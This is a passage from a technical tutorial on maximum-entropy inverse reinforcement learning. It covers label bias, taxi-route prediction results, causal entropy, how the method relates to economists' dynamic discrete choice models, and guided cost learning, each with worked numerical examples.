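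Suppose the robot arm has three routes to its goal, which pass close to an obstacle zero, one and two times, and the expert averages 0.5 close passes per run. At $\theta = 0$ the routes are equally likely and the model averages one close pass, so the first step lowers the weight. The model's average matches the expert's at $\theta \approx -0.83$, where the three routes have probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12 and the entropy is 0.90. Splitting the runs equally between the first two routes would give the same average, but the entropy would be only 0.69 and the third route would have zero probability.

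If the model matches the expert's feature averages exactly, the units of the features don't matter, because rescaling a feature rescales its weight and doesn't change the distribution. But these averages are estimated from a limited number of demonstrations, so the model never matches the expert's true behaviour exactly. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the bound on this sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and that allowing for the error amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights.

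### Summing over paths without listing them

The gradient needs an average over all trajectories. With four actions and 50 steps there are $4^{50}$ action sequences, about $10^{30}$, so listing them is hopeless. The sum has a recursive structure, however. Let $Z(s)$ be the total weight of all paths from state $s$ to the goal. Every path starts with some action, so

$$Z(s) = \sum_a \exp\big(r_\theta(s,a)\big)\,Z(s'),$$

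where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to and $Z$ is 1 at the goal. A backward pass from the goal fills in these values. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then its share of the sum. A forward pass starts with probability 1 at the initial state and uses these shares to compute how often the model visits each state and takes each action. Multiplying the frequencies by the features gives the model's side of the gradient. The cost grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

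The arm's earlier choice between one route on the left of an obstacle and two on the right has the same structure as a choice among three roads from A to B. Roads 1 and 2 share their first move and then fork, while road 3 is separate from the start. Each road again takes two moves that cost 1 each. At the fork, $Z = 2e^{-1} \approx 0.74$, and at the midpoint of road 3, $Z = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The shared move from A therefore has a weight of $e^{-1}\times 0.74 \approx 0.27$, and the first move of road 3 has a weight of about 0.14. The forward pass sends two thirds of the probability to the fork, where it splits evenly, so each road ends up with $1/3$.

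Taking logarithms turns the recursion into $\log Z(s) = \log\sum_a\exp\big(r_\theta(s,a) + \log Z(s')\big)$. This is the soft Bellman equation with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, and $\log Z(s)$ is the soft value.

The sum over paths of unlimited length can be infinite even when every reward is negative, because the number of paths may grow faster than their weights shrink. If two actions each have a reward of $-0.5$ and neither reaches the goal, every extra step multiplies the total weight by $2e^{-0.5}$, about 1.2. Implementations therefore limit path length or discount the rewards.

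### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues used a graph like the one above to argue against action-based models. A Boltzmann policy on optimal values compares moves only by their best continuations, so it gives the three roads probabilities $1/4$, $1/4$ and $1/2$, as it did for the arm's routes. Road 3 gets more probability because it has no forks, even though it is no better than the others.

Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term borrowed from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. Under an action-based model, a path competes for probability only with the alternatives at each fork, not with paths that branched off earlier. As a result, they note, equally good paths can have different probabilities, and the best path may not be the most probable. For example, if road 3 cost 2.1 instead of 2, the Boltzmann policy would give it a probability of 0.48, against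 0.26 for each of the better roads. The probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. With the original costs, if the roads stay separate until they reach B, a driver going from B to A chooses among three equally good moves at once, and the same policy gives each road $1/3$.

Label bias can also distort the learned reward. If an expert uses each road a third of the time, the Boltzmann policy can fit the first choice only by making the shared side better than road 3 by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A planner using this reward would then prefer roads 1 and 2 only because there are two of them.

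Whether this counts as a fault depends on the expert. People may not treat every path as a separate option, especially when some paths are nearly the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this by asking people to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right, similar to the first and just as long. If people chose each path in proportion to its exponentiated reward, the left path's share should fall to 23%, but 41% chose it. The model they proposed, which divides a path's weight by its similarity to the other paths, predicted 47.5%.

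A Boltzmann policy that first chose between left and right would also have predicted 47.5%, although Bobu and colleagues did not include one. In their experiment, label bias would have been closer to the truth than giving equally good paths equal probabilities. The evidence is thin because it comes from one grid and only 37 people saw the extra paths. That sample gives the 41% a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which only just excludes 23%.

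### Predicting taxi routes

In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the two kinds of model on over 100,000 miles of GPS data, recorded from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They fitted the traces to a road network with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions, and split them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each type of road and the number of each kind of turn. All trips shared the same weights and differed only in their start and destination.

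Ziebart and colleagues used three baselines. The first predicted the fastest route given the roads' speeds. The second, maximum-margin planning, is an earlier IRL method for finding a reward that makes the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a margin. The third, an action-based model, was the Boltzmann policy on optimal values. They evaluated it twice, using its most probable route and then the route with the lowest learned cost.

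| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantage was statistically significant at the 1% level. Its lead over the action-based model was small for predicting a single route. Under maximum entropy, the most probable route is also the highest-reward route, so the last two rows compare the two learned rewards on equal terms. They differ by about one percentage point of distance. Replacing the action-based model's most probable route with its highest-reward route improved its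 result by another 0.4 points, which roughly measures how much label bias directly harmed the predictions.

The difference in log-probability is larger. A gap of 1.06 means maximum entropy made a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable. It's hard to say how much of this comes from the objective. To save time and avoid cycles, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a limited class of reasonably good paths instead of all paths. Spreading probability over fewer paths raises the probability of each, so this choice would explain some of the gap if the reported scores used the same class. The action-based model's loss is also not convex, so its optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution.

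Adding better features helped more than changing the objective. After Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, the shared distance rose to 82.6%, while the fastest-route baseline stayed at about 72.5%.

The 2008 algorithm did much worse in a later test on taxi trips in Porto. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. The older algorithm matched about an order of magnitude less of the true distance than a rule that always takes the shortest route. Snoswell and colleagues' own algorithm, which fits the same maximum-entropy model but computes the gradient exactly, beat that rule. They attribute the older algorithm's failure to its approximate gradients. Ziebart and colleagues may have avoided the problem in Pittsburgh by limiting the class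 of paths. The Porto failure is evidence against the older way of computing the gradient, since the same maximum-entropy objective did well there with exact gradients.

### How random outcomes break the model

A road network is close to deterministic, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplied the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its transitions:

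$$p_\theta(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Ziebart and colleagues presented this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. It can be very inaccurate in other cases, because a high reward for a lucky outcome can outweigh that outcome's low probability.

Suppose the arm can take a slow, safe route with a total reward of 0, or reach quickly past a glass. The quick reach succeeds half the time, for a reward of 3, and breaks the glass half the time, for a reward of $-100$. Its expected reward is $-48.5$, so a sensible agent would take the safe route. In the formula, the safe route has a weight of $e^0 = 1$, the successful reach $\tfrac12 e^3 \approx 10$, and the broken glass almost zero. The model therefore predicts that the arm will reach quickly 91% of the time and almost always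 succeed. No policy could produce this distribution, because the arm does not control whether the reach succeeds. Gleave and Toyer use a similar gamble and describe the error as letting the agent choose the outcome it wants for a small deduction from its reward, here $\log 2$.

Fitting this model also produces wrong rewards. Suppose an expert tries the quick reach in 1% of runs, succeeding in 0.5% and breaking a glass in 0.5%, and the reward has a separate weight for each outcome. To match these frequencies, the model must give both outcomes the same reward, about $-4.6$, and so treat success and breakage as equally bad. The demonstrations determine only the average of the two rewards, $-4.6$, so a reward of 3 for success and about $-12$ for breakage fits the expert just as well.

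Snoswell and colleagues give the formula a cleaner derivation. Let $q(\tau)$ be the product of the transition probabilities alone. The 2008 distribution minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ while matching the expert's features. This makes the problem easy to see, because the minimisation keeps $p$ close to the true dynamics but may change the odds of an outcome to match the features.

They also proved that the 2008 algorithm computes this model's feature expectations incorrectly when outcomes are random. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and the algorithm returns the same visit frequencies whatever the reward is. They then compared algorithms on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid of slippery ice with holes, using 50 demonstrations. To measure error, they took the optimal policy for the learned reward and added up its shortfall in true value over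 all states. The exact algorithm had an average error of 55, and the 2008 algorithm had an error of 634.

The exact algorithm's remaining error came from demonstrations that failed by chance. Even optimal policies reach the goal in only about 82% of episodes on FrozenLake. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed episodes from the demonstrations, the error fell to zero, as one would expect from a model that treats falling through the ice as the expert's choice.

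### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed the problem by changing which entropy the model maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts. One comes from the agent's choices and the other from the randomness of the transitions. Maximising the total gives the agent credit for actions with unpredictable results, such as the reach past the glass. Causal entropy keeps only the agent's part:

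$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each action depends only on what has happened so far, and the dynamics are given. The optimisation now solves for the policy, so it can no longer change the probabilities of an action's outcomes. The expected features must still match the expert's.

Gleave and Toyer work through the solution. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the features of a single step, so that the reward is $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each action probability to zero gives

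$$\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\big(r_\theta(s_k,a_k) - \log\pi(a_k \mid s_k)\big)\,\Big|\,s_t,a_t\Big] - c(s_t),$$

where $c(s_t)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Call the first two terms on the right $Q(s_t,a_t)$. Then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - c(s))$, and because the probabilities sum to 1, $c(s) = \log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. This is the soft value $V(s)$. At the next step, $Q - \log\pi$ equals $V$ for every action, so the expectation over the future reduces to $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$. The result is the soft Bellman equations with $\alpha = 1$, and the maximum-causal-entropy model is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$.

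The difference from 2008 comes down to how each model averages over the next state:

$$\text{2008:}\quad Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \log\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')} \qquad\quad \text{2010:}\quad Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

For the quick reach, the first formula gives $\log(\tfrac12e^3 + \tfrac12e^{-100}) \approx 2.3$ and the second gives $-48.5$. The soft-optimal policy therefore tries the reach with probability of about $10^{-21}$. When an action has only one possible outcome, both formulas reduce to $r_\theta(s,a) + V(s')$, and the two models are the same.

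The gradient is still expert features minus model features, but the forward pass now uses the soft-optimal policy and the true transition probabilities. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that, among all predictors of the expert's actions, this policy minimises the worst-case log-loss over behaviours with the same feature expectations as the expert. They state that the entropy problem is convex, whereas Gleave and Toyer say that it generally isn't. Both can be right because convexity depends on the choice of variables. The problem is convex in the joint probabilities of action sequences but not in the individual action probabilities, because the probability of reaching a state depends on the product of earlier action probabilities.

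To compare the models, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey simulated three agents that chased and avoided each other on a 4×4 grid. Each agent's attempts to move succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. The models trained on five sequences of 40 steps, then predicted the agents' actions in a sixth. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the actions better than a model of the 2008 type. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey attribute this to the older model's unrealistic treatment of random transitions.

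They also tested how well a controller performs when it optimises the learned cost. The demonstrations were five noisy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. No cost function made these attempts optimal, and the controller from maximum-margin planning did poorly on the true cost. The controller trained on the causal-entropy cost did better than the demonstrations. Because the true cost was a quadratic function of the state and action, and the model matched the corresponding quadratic features, the controller's expected cost was guaranteed to be no higher than the demonstrator's.

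## When maximum entropy and action likelihood are the same objective, 2010–2022

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey subtract the model's expected features from the expert's in the pseudocode for their causal-entropy algorithm, and label the result as the gradient of the log-probability of the expert's actions. The likelihood version of action matching maximises this log-probability, so the two outer objectives are the same under certain conditions. Gleave and Toyer wrote out a proof for tasks of fixed length, and Zeng and colleagues proved a related result for discounted tasks with no fixed end.

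### Why the soft values cancel

Let $Q_\theta$ and $V_\theta$ be the soft values for the reward $r_\theta$, with $\alpha = 1$. The soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)$. Replacing $Q_\theta$ with the right side of its soft Bellman equation, multiplying step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and adding up the steps of a trajectory gives

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] - V_\theta(s_t)\Big).$$

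If every action has only one possible outcome, the expectation is simply $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$. Step $t$ then adds $\gamma^{t+1}V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it again. The sum telescopes, and only the soft value of the start state survives. If outcomes are random, the terms no longer cancel along each trajectory, but they still cancel on average, provided that the expert's transitions follow the same probabilities that the inner loop uses. Averaging over the expert's trajectories gives

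$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The left side is the action likelihood, and the right side is the expert's return minus a normalising term, which is the form of the maximum-entropy objective. When outcomes are deterministic and $\gamma = 1$, the soft value of the start state is $\log Z(\theta)$, so the right side equals $-L_{\text{ME}}(\theta)$.

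With discounting ($\gamma < 1$), the identity holds for discounted causal entropy, which weights the entropy at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, but not for a model that exponentiates each trajectory's discounted reward. For example, suppose all rewards are zero and the agent's only choice is between two actions at the second step. There are two trajectories, so $\log Z = \log 2$, but the soft value of the start state is $\gamma\log 2$.

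To find the gradient, note that the derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so $\nabla V_\theta(s) = \sum_a\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\nabla Q_\theta(s,a)$. The derivative of $Q_\theta$ is $\nabla r_\theta$ plus the discounted expectation of $\nabla V_\theta$ at the next state. Substituting one equation into the other, step after step, turns $\nabla V_\theta(s_0)$ into the total of $\nabla r_\theta$ that the soft-optimal policy expects to collect. The gradient of the action likelihood is therefore

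$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla r_\theta$ is the feature vector, so the formula reduces to the feature difference that maximum entropy uses as its gradient. The formula also holds for a neural network, but Gleave and Toyer point out that the justification from matching features no longer applies.

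For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximising the action likelihood is the dual of maximising causal entropy subject to matching the expert's features. The two problems' optimal values differ only in sign, because $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the soft-optimal policy's expected reward plus its entropy. Once the features match, the policy's expected reward cancels the expert's in the log-likelihood, leaving minus the entropy.

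The likelihood is also concave in $\theta$ in this case, so it has no poor local optima. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had counted this as an advantage of maximum entropy over Boltzmann policies computed from optimal values. It comes from the soft-optimal policy and the linear reward, since scoring actions one at a time under that policy gives the same concave function.

The proof requires a soft-optimal policy, an inner loop that solves for it exactly, a log loss that weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and expert data generated under the same dynamics that the inner loop uses.

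### One expert, two policy models

The label-bias graph also shows how much the policy model matters. In this graph, roads 1 and 2 from A to B share their first move, and road 3 is separate. Suppose each road has a reward of $-2$, road 3 has an extra reward of $w$, and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. The expert takes road 3 on 60% of trips and each of the others on 20%.

Maximum entropy weights the roads in the ratio $1:1:e^w$, so it fits the expert when $e^w/(e^w+2) = 0.6$, or $w = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Action likelihood with the soft-optimal policy leads to the same equation, since at A road 3 has value $-2+w$ and the shared move has value $-2+\ln 2$, because two roads continue from it.

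The two sides of the identity also agree numerically. The average log-likelihood is $0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.67$ for the first move and $0.4\ln 0.5 \approx -0.28$ for the choice at the fork, or $-0.95$ in total. The expert's average return is $-2 + 0.6\times 1.10 \approx -1.34$, and the soft value of A is $-2+\ln 5 \approx -0.39$. The return minus the soft value is also $-0.95$.

If we keep the action likelihood but use the Boltzmann policy on optimal values, the shared move is worth only $-2$, so the fit requires $e^w/(e^w+1) = 0.6$, which gives $w = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. This model reproduces the expert just as well, with the same log-likelihood of $-0.95$. No amount of data from these roads could distinguish the two models, but they make different predictions if road 2 closes.

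| Policy model | Fitted $w$ | Share of trips on road 3, all roads open | Share after road 2 closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 1.10 | 60% | 75% |
| Boltzmann on optimal values | 0.41 | 60% | 60% |

The soft-optimal model keeps the odds between road 3 and road 1 at three to one. In the Boltzmann model, the second shared road was never an advantage, so removing it doesn't change the prediction. Both rows come from matching the expert's actions and differ only because of the policy model. Which prediction is better depends on the expert. In the experiment by Bobu and colleagues, adding paths that resembled an existing one hardly changed how often people went the other way, which is closer to the second row.

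The choice of planner also matters after the reward has been learned. A soft-optimal policy trained on $w = \ln 1.5$ would take road 3 on only 43% of trips, even with all the roads open. Fitting a reward with one policy model and then training with another can therefore produce a policy that matches the demonstrations less closely, even if the fit was perfect.

### The same model in economics

Economists had been fitting rewards by action likelihood for two decades before the causal-entropy paper. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has the same two loops as IRL, and its outer loop maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices.

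These models assume that people always pick the best action given what they know. Their choices look random to the researcher because the reward for action $a$ is $r(s,a) + \epsilon_a$, where $\epsilon_a$ is a shock that the decision maker sees before choosing but the researcher never sees. For example, Zurcher might have known about an odd engine noise that wasn't in the records.

The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\epsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$ up to a shift. The probability that no action is worth more than $x$ is then a product over the actions:

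$$\prod_a\exp\big(-e^{Q(s,a)-x}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

This is the same Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best action is therefore the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation. A similar calculation shows that action $a$ is best with probability $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, as in the soft-optimal policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with mean-zero shocks of unit scale, the economists' model has the same values, policy and distribution over trajectories as the entropy model with $\alpha = 1$. It is therefore impossible to tell from recorded states and actions which of the two models produced them.

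The shocks also explain the $\ln 2$ at the fork. A driver who reaches the fork sees two new shocks and takes the better road, and the expected maximum of two mean-zero Gumbel shocks is $\ln 2$. The soft-optimal driver accounts for this benefit when choosing at A. A driver following the Boltzmann policy on optimal values reacts to the shocks at the current junction but plans as if there will be none later, which is odd if the shocks recur on every trip.

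*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) noted that maximum entropy and the economists' shocks lead to the same policy, and called for closer study of the connection. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) then showed that Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy maximise the same action log-likelihood and, for linear rewards, have the same gradient.

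Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists mainly use learned rewards to predict the effects of untried policies, while machine-learning researchers mainly use them to train agents. Their example of the economists' use is a model of Danish car ownership. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been one of the highest in the world, and it has varied too little to show directly what a lower tax would do. The fitted preferences implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off while raising more revenue from cars and cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

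The answers to such welfare questions depend on how one interprets the randomness in the fitted model, and the data cannot settle which interpretation is correct. Suppose road 2 closes and the soft-optimal model is right. If the randomness comes from shocks that the driver cares about, the closure lowers the driver's expected value from $-2+\ln 5$ to $-2+\ln 4$, a loss of 0.22 per trip. If it comes from mistakes, only the reward itself counts, and the driver's average reward rises by 0.16 because fewer trips use the inferior roads.

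Rewards that produce the same choice probabilities have the same likelihood, so switching between the two objectives cannot determine which reward is correct. Researchers need an additional assumption, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of setting the reward to zero for an outside option, such as declining every offer.

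### What finite samples add

In a deterministic problem, the soft values cancel along every trajectory, so the two objectives agree even on a single demonstration. Random outcomes leave a remainder. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, show that the action log-likelihood of a finite dataset $\mathcal{D}$ equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[R_\theta(\tau) - V_\theta(s_0)\big] + \sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] - V_\theta(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

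The first term is the maximum-entropy objective computed from the data. The second compares the expected soft value after each of the expert's actions with the soft value of the state that actually followed. This second term measures chance in the state transitions, and it averages out only over many demonstrations.

Zeng, Hong and Garcia recommend maximising the first term alone, using the true distribution of start states. They argue that this term approximates the ideal likelihood better when there are many states, because the recorded transitions may describe the dynamics poorly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, their bound implies that, for any given reward function, the first term computed from 100 demonstrations is within about 14 of its ideal value with 95% probability. This guarantee is loose, because a trajectory's total reward can be at most 100. With 10,000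 demonstrations, the bound falls to about 1.4.

But the comparison can go the other way. Suppose the robot arm chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 0, and a quick reach that is equally likely to succeed or break a glass. Success and breakage again have separate unknown rewards. In ten demonstrations, the expert takes the safe route eight times and reaches quickly twice, succeeding both times. Action likelihood fits the expert's 20% rate of quick reaches by setting the average of the two rewards to $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$.

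Maximum entropy requires a policy that matches a success rate of 20% and a breakage rate of zero. No policy can do this, so the objective has no best reward. Raising the reward for success by $c$ and lowering the reward for breakage by $c$ leaves the soft value of the start state unchanged but increases the expert's average return in the data by $0.2c$, and the optimiser can repeat this forever. If one of the two reaches had broken the glass, the two objectives would have agreed exactly.

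For a fixed reward, both objectives are unbiased estimates of the same ideal likelihood, so neither is always more accurate. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey exclude the arm's problem by assuming that some policy can achieve the feature totals. They note that this holds if one computes the expert's totals using the known dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues had suggested a similar repair in 2008, running the fitted policy in the decision process to improve the estimates of the expert's features.

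Maximum entropy has two practical advantages over the empirical action likelihood. Its gradient needs the policy's expected features only from the start states, whereas the likelihood's gradient needs them from every recorded state and action. Its objective is also concave for linear rewards, because it subtracts the soft value, which is convex. The soft value is convex because it is a maximum over policies of functions that are linear in $\theta$. The luck term both adds and subtracts soft values, so it can remove this concavity. Zeng, Hong and Garcia report that the likelihood for one of Rust's groups of buses is not concave.

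Recordings that stop before the task ends leave another remainder, $\gamma^T V_\theta(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the last recorded state. Action likelihood needs no change, because it scores only the recorded actions. A maximum-entropy learner that compares the expert's 50 steps with the policy's behaviour over an unlimited future would underestimate how much the expert cares about every feature.

### What else can separate the objectives

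Log loss and squared error on the action probabilities can lead to different rewards only if no reward reproduces the expert exactly. Suppose the expert takes road 3 on 60% of trips both before and after road 2 closes, and the data contain equal numbers of trips from each period. No single $w$ gives a soft-optimal policy that matches the expert in both periods. Log loss is lowest at $w \approx 0.76$, which predicts 52% before the closure and 68% after it, for an average of 60%, as feature matching requires. Squared error is lowest at $w \approx 0.79$, where the average is slightly above 60%. The difference is small here, but Ratia and colleagues' sailing results show that it can be very large when a few wrong actions have serious consequences.

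For continuous torques, squared error discards more information. If the reward for a single step is $-c(a-a^*)^2$, the soft-optimal policy is a normal distribution with mean $a^*$ and variance $1/(2c)$. Squared error on the mean is the same for every $c$, while maximizing log-likelihood fits $c$ to the spread of the expert's actions. A reward learned by squared error may therefore have the right peak but an arbitrary scale.

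Action-matching losses often count every recorded step equally, but the telescoping proof requires weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With equal weights, the sum has an extra term, $-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}V_\theta(s_t)$, which vanishes only if $\gamma = 1$. If the reward can reproduce the expert, any positive weights favour the same policy. If it can't, the weights determine which states the policy fits less well. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the fiftieth step has a weight below 0.01, so mistakes late in the arm's task barely affect the discounted maximum-entropy objective, while an equally weighted loss counts them as much as early ones.

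The identity also fails when the inner loop stops before the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. Suppose the reward for road 3 is already at its correct value, $\ln 3$, but the policy is still the one computed for $w = 0$ and takes road 3 on only a third of trips. The feature difference is then $0.60 - 0.33 = 0.27$, so the outer loop keeps raising a reward that is already correct. Zeng and colleagues designed their single-loop likelihood algorithm to limit this lag. An action-matching method that differentiates through the unfinished policy update would follow a different gradient, because the feature difference is the derivative of the likelihood only when the policy is soft-optimal.

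Sanghvi and colleagues measured the effect of approximating the inner loop by comparing the exact method with two approximations from economics. The conditional choice probability method, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, estimates the expert's policy from the data, computes soft values as if the agent will follow that policy, and improves the policy by one step. The nested pseudo-likelihood method repeats this process, starting each round from the previous round's policy. Neither method has to solve the full decision problem after every change to the reward.

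On a 64×64 grid, training took 10,699 seconds with the exact method, 341 with nested pseudo-likelihood and 104 with conditional choice probabilities. With many demonstrations, all three learned similarly good rewards. On a grid with obstacles, where three simple features described every state, the exact method did well with few demonstrations and the approximations did poorly. Sanghvi and colleagues had predicted this, because a few trajectories are enough to estimate three feature totals but not the expert's policy in every state. In a version of the Mountain Car task with 10,000 states and a separate feature for each, all the methods did poorly until they had about 400 trajectories. The approximations therefore save time with little loss in reward quality when data are plentiful, but they can lose the main benefit of good features when data are scarce.

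Current applications often rely on the identity while meeting its conditions only roughly. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define maximum-entropy IRL as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, then train the reward by matching features. Their policy chooses from a sampled list of possible payments and learns by gradient updates that alternate with reward updates. A model of the payment system, adapted from the company's risk controls, supplies the responses to generated payments. If that model differed from the real system, or the policy lagged behind the reward, the feature difference would depart from the gradient of the log-likelihood.

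Action matching cannot be used when demonstrations don't record actions, as when a video of the arm shows its joint angles but not its torques. Maximum entropy can still work if the reward depends only on the state, because the expert's return can then be computed from the states alone. By the identity, the expert's average return minus the soft value of the start state estimates the likelihood of the unrecorded actions. Computing the soft value still requires the true dynamics, and the estimate is subject to the same luck as the two quick reaches past the glass.

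## Sampling and adversarial versions of maximum entropy, 2016–2021

The backward pass that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes stores a value for every state. That worked for 300,000 road segments, but the state of a robot arm with seven joints consists of seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each into only ten intervals would produce a table with $10^{14}$ entries, and computing each entry would require summing over every combination of seven torques. The backward pass also requires knowing where every action leads, which is rarely possible when an arm handles unfamiliar objects.

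Between 2016 and 2021, researchers replaced the table with samples from a learned policy. Their update rules look different, but each raises the reward where the expert went and lowers it where the current policy goes.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the partition function by importance sampling. Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that the current policy produces trajectory $\tau$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum over all trajectories into an average over $M$ sampled ones:

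$$Z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

With $N$ demonstrations, each outer step then moves the reward's parameters in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_{j=1}^M\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\nabla R_\theta(\tau_j).$$

The first term raises the reward along the demonstrations, and the second lowers it along the policy's trajectories. The method needs no formula for the dynamics, because the transition probabilities cancel out of the weights.

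The estimate is most accurate when $q$ is proportional to $\exp R_\theta$, because all the weights are then equal. Training the policy to maximise reward plus entropy moves $q$ towards this distribution, so the inner loop also produces good samples. Finn and colleagues alternated small policy steps with reward updates instead of solving the inner loop each time.

The weights make the estimates of $Z$ and the gradient unreliable when the policy rarely takes a good route. Suppose the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, both trajectories have a reward of 0, and the policy goes right in 1% of runs. The true $Z$ is 2. A run on the left has a weight of about 1, and a run on the right has a weight of 100. In a batch of 20 runs, there is an 82% chance that none goes right, and the estimate is then about 1. If exactly one goes right, the estimate is about 6, and that run gets 84% of the weight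 in the gradient instead of the correct 50%. The estimates average 2 over many batches, but no single batch of 20 gives an estimate close to 2. The problem is worse in longer tasks. If the policy's action probabilities are all 10% too low over 50 steps, the weight is too high by a factor of $(1/0.9)^{50}$, or about 194.

Small batches can also leave the loss without a minimum. If no sample resembles the demonstrations, raising the demonstrations' reward doesn't change the estimate of $Z$, so it always lowers the loss. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently. They fixed it by adding demonstrations to the samples and estimating each demonstration's probability with a Gaussian fit.

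On a real PR2 robot, the method placed a dish in the correct slot of a rack in every trial. Relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that samples from a fixed distribution, never succeeded.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

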